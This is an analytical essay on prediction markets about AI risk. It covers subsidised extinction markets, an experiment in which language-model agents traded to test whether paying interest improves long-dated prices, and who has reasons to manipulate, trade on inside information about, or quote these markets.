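A sponsor can make an extinction market deep at little financial risk. An LMSR that opens at 2% with b = 100,000 can lose at most about 2,000 units if humanity survives, and nobody would be left to collect the 391,000 it could owe otherwise. Moving the price from 2% to 7% would then cost a trader about 5,200 units. But the price would be no more informative, because traders would still have no reason to reveal how likely they think extinction is.

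Other question-writers have looked for something that can be paid out:

- One Manifold question settles on how likely the typical respondent to the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI thinks extremely bad outcomes are, and it closes in 2027.
- Another Manifold question promises a poll in 2100, asking philosophers, forecasters and "superintelligences" how high people in 2023 should have put the risk from AI. A commenter asked what would happen if the question's author were dead by then.
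- Scrooge McDuck proposed approaching AI risk through something more falsifiable, noting that in plagues, wars and financial crashes the worst cases are disproportionately worse than the middling ones. Bets on middling AI disasters would leave plenty of people alive to be paid, though getting from those prices to a probability of extinction takes an assumption about the shape of that curve.

The survey question is the most practical because traders get their money back within a year or so. But its price forecasts the experts' median answer, which could be wrong.

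### Paying interest on bets

Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024, and Polymarket followed in September 2025. By early 2026 they were paying 3.25% and 4% a year, respectively. If a trader earns the same interest on her No shares as she would in a bank, she loses no interest by waiting for the market to resolve, and the 2% she expects to earn from undoing a price push from 2% to 7% is in addition to that interest.

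Maresca tested the idea with language models, because no market lasting more than about a year and a half had both opened and settled since the payments began. Ten copies of GPT-5.2 each started with $10,000 and traded through an order book for ten rounds. Half had instructions to accept high risk and half medium risk. The event had a true probability of either 5% or 95%. No trader knew the probability, but each saw 200 random draws from it, enough for a fairly accurate estimate.

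The event would settle in four days or two years. Traders could put their remaining cash into a safe asset, which returned 8% over the two years, or a risky one, which returned 20% on average. In half the sessions, they also earned the safe rate on the market value of their positions. Maresca ran 100 sessions of each combination.

| | 4 days, no interest | 2 years, no interest | 4 days, interest | 2 years, interest |
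|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price, in points | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Share of traders' wealth in the market at the end | 74.9% | 16.9% | 74.4% | 61.6% |
| Final gap between best buying and selling offers, in cents | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Total trading | $135,000 | $120,000 | $144,000 | $157,000 |

The long wait added 0.7 points to the average error, and paying interest removed about 83% of that. Antweiler's model, adapted to this set-up, had predicted an error of about six points, and Page and Clemen's estimates from Intrade ranged from 4.7 to 10.9. Maresca suspects that some of the error others had blamed on waiting came from uncertainty, because events far in the future are harder to forecast, whereas these traders had equally good information however long the wait.

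Interest had a much larger effect on how much money traders kept in the market, which more than tripled. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, the amount of money traders have available largely determines how much of a price push they undo, and Maresca suggests that interest might therefore protect long-running markets against manipulation. The experiment didn't test this, because nobody in it tried to push the price. Interest also didn't significantly narrow the final gap between buying and selling offers, so moving the last price in a quiet moment might be nearly as easy as it is without interest.

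The simulated market was also more favorable to trading than a real one about AI risk. Maresca dropped cautious traders from the experiment after they mostly stayed out of the market in pilot runs, so participation looks higher than it would with a full range of people. Every trader also had good evidence about the true probability. Interest compensates people for waiting, but it doesn't help them judge whether 2% or 7% is the right probability, or let them collect on an extinction bet.

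Few sponsors pay for depth in prediction markets. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* post (March 2026) quotes Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who explains that whoever subsidises an automated market maker pays for a forecast that everybody else can read for free. Buterin hopes that hedgers, who accept an average loss in return for insurance, will supply the money instead. Two people from Manifold have announced MNX, an exchange intended for such hedgers, which will offer contracts on AI progress.

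Hedging would bring money into AI markets but could also bias the prices. An investor with a lot of money in chip companies might pay 10 cents for a contract on an AI pause that she thinks has a 6% chance, because it pays out when her shares fall. She isn't trying to mislead anyone, but people who read the price as a probability would overestimate the chance of a pause.

### Who has a reason to move these prices

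Investors are the largest group with money at stake. A pause in AI training or a strict law would affect the value of AI companies and their suppliers, and Anthropic's plan to go public gives its investors and their rivals an interest in any price related to the company. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* had drawn $319,365 by early November 2026. In the bracket from $2.00 to $2.25 trillion, a Yes share cost 11.1 cents to buy and could be sold for about 3 cents. The page displayed 7%, the midpoint between the two prices.

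Campaigners on both sides of AI regulation have a reason to move these prices, since a high price on catastrophe helps groups that want strict regulation and a low price helps groups that oppose it. The displayed odds on a bill may also influence whether lobbyists and legislators think it is worth their effort.

No one has documented an attempt to mislead readers by pushing the price of an AI-risk question. The known pushes are Rasooly and Rozzi's, which covered about 70 AI questions. The lack of documented attempts is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a bet of a few hundred mana or dollars on an obscure question would attract little notice.

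Insiders, however, have traded. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, was preparing a statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A Manifold user who knew of it opened a question on whether a prominent statement about AI risk would appear by the end of the month. Bets of about 300 mana ($3) were enough to make the early price jump. Other people who had seen or heard of the statement bought Yes, while outsiders with no reason to expect one kept betting the price back down.

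The Center asked the question's creator to delete it, fearing a leak before its press release was ready. He sold his shares and hid comments, which attracted more attention. Some insiders then filled the discussion with jokes, and some outsiders concluded that the price was high only because people were playing along. According to one of the buyers, a few insiders also agreed not to buy above 55%, so they could keep buying cheap shares. The price stayed near 50% until shortly before the statement came out on 30 May. This was manipulation for profit inside the market, similar to the delaying and bluffing in Chen and colleagues' models, and it kept the forecast too low for days.

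Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* (2026) relays a Wired report that OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential information to trade with real money on prediction markets, including Polymarket. The company has not named the person or described the trades. Gizmodo adds that the data firm Unusual Whales had flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as possibly informed by people inside OpenAI, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. Those were bets on products, and trades based on real information would have made the prices more accurate.

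Traders are also more likely to believe a price push on questions such as whether a company will announce AGI or pause training. The company's staff may know the answer, and traders have learned that staff sometimes bet. Anyone who sees a sudden purchase has good reason to suspect an insider, and so little reason to bet against the buyer.

### Who quotes them

News sites and widely read blogs quote market prices on AI questions, often without saying how much money is behind them. The Information has cited odds of 11% to 15% on Kalshi and Polymarket that OpenAI would announce AGI in the following year, and even odds on Manifold that AGI will arrive by 2036. In an article on the safety-law contract, Miller took its 13% price as a sign of consensus among bettors, though the price had been 28% two weeks earlier. Miller did mention the total volume.

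Platforms advertise their markets' prices. On 10 October 2026, Polymarket posted on the social network X that there was a 40% chance of Anthropic pausing AI training by the end of the month. The same day, *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026), an article on the financial site 24/7 Wall St., repeated the figure and called it "far too high for investors with exposure to AI infrastructure to ignore". The article gave neither the volume nor the depth of the market, so an investor who sold chip shares because of it could not have known from the article how much money it would take to move the price.

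Government officials don't appear to have cited an AI-risk price in public, but they can encounter such prices in what they read. In March 2026, after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Astral Codex Ten used several markets to argue that the company had barely suffered. One, a Polymarket contract on whether Anthropic would reach a $500 billion valuation that year, had dropped from 90% to 76% and recovered to 83%. The post's author wrote that the markets had made a counterintuitive view clear enough that he basically believed it. About two weeks later, a trader could have moved that contract from 90% to 75% with roughly $370.
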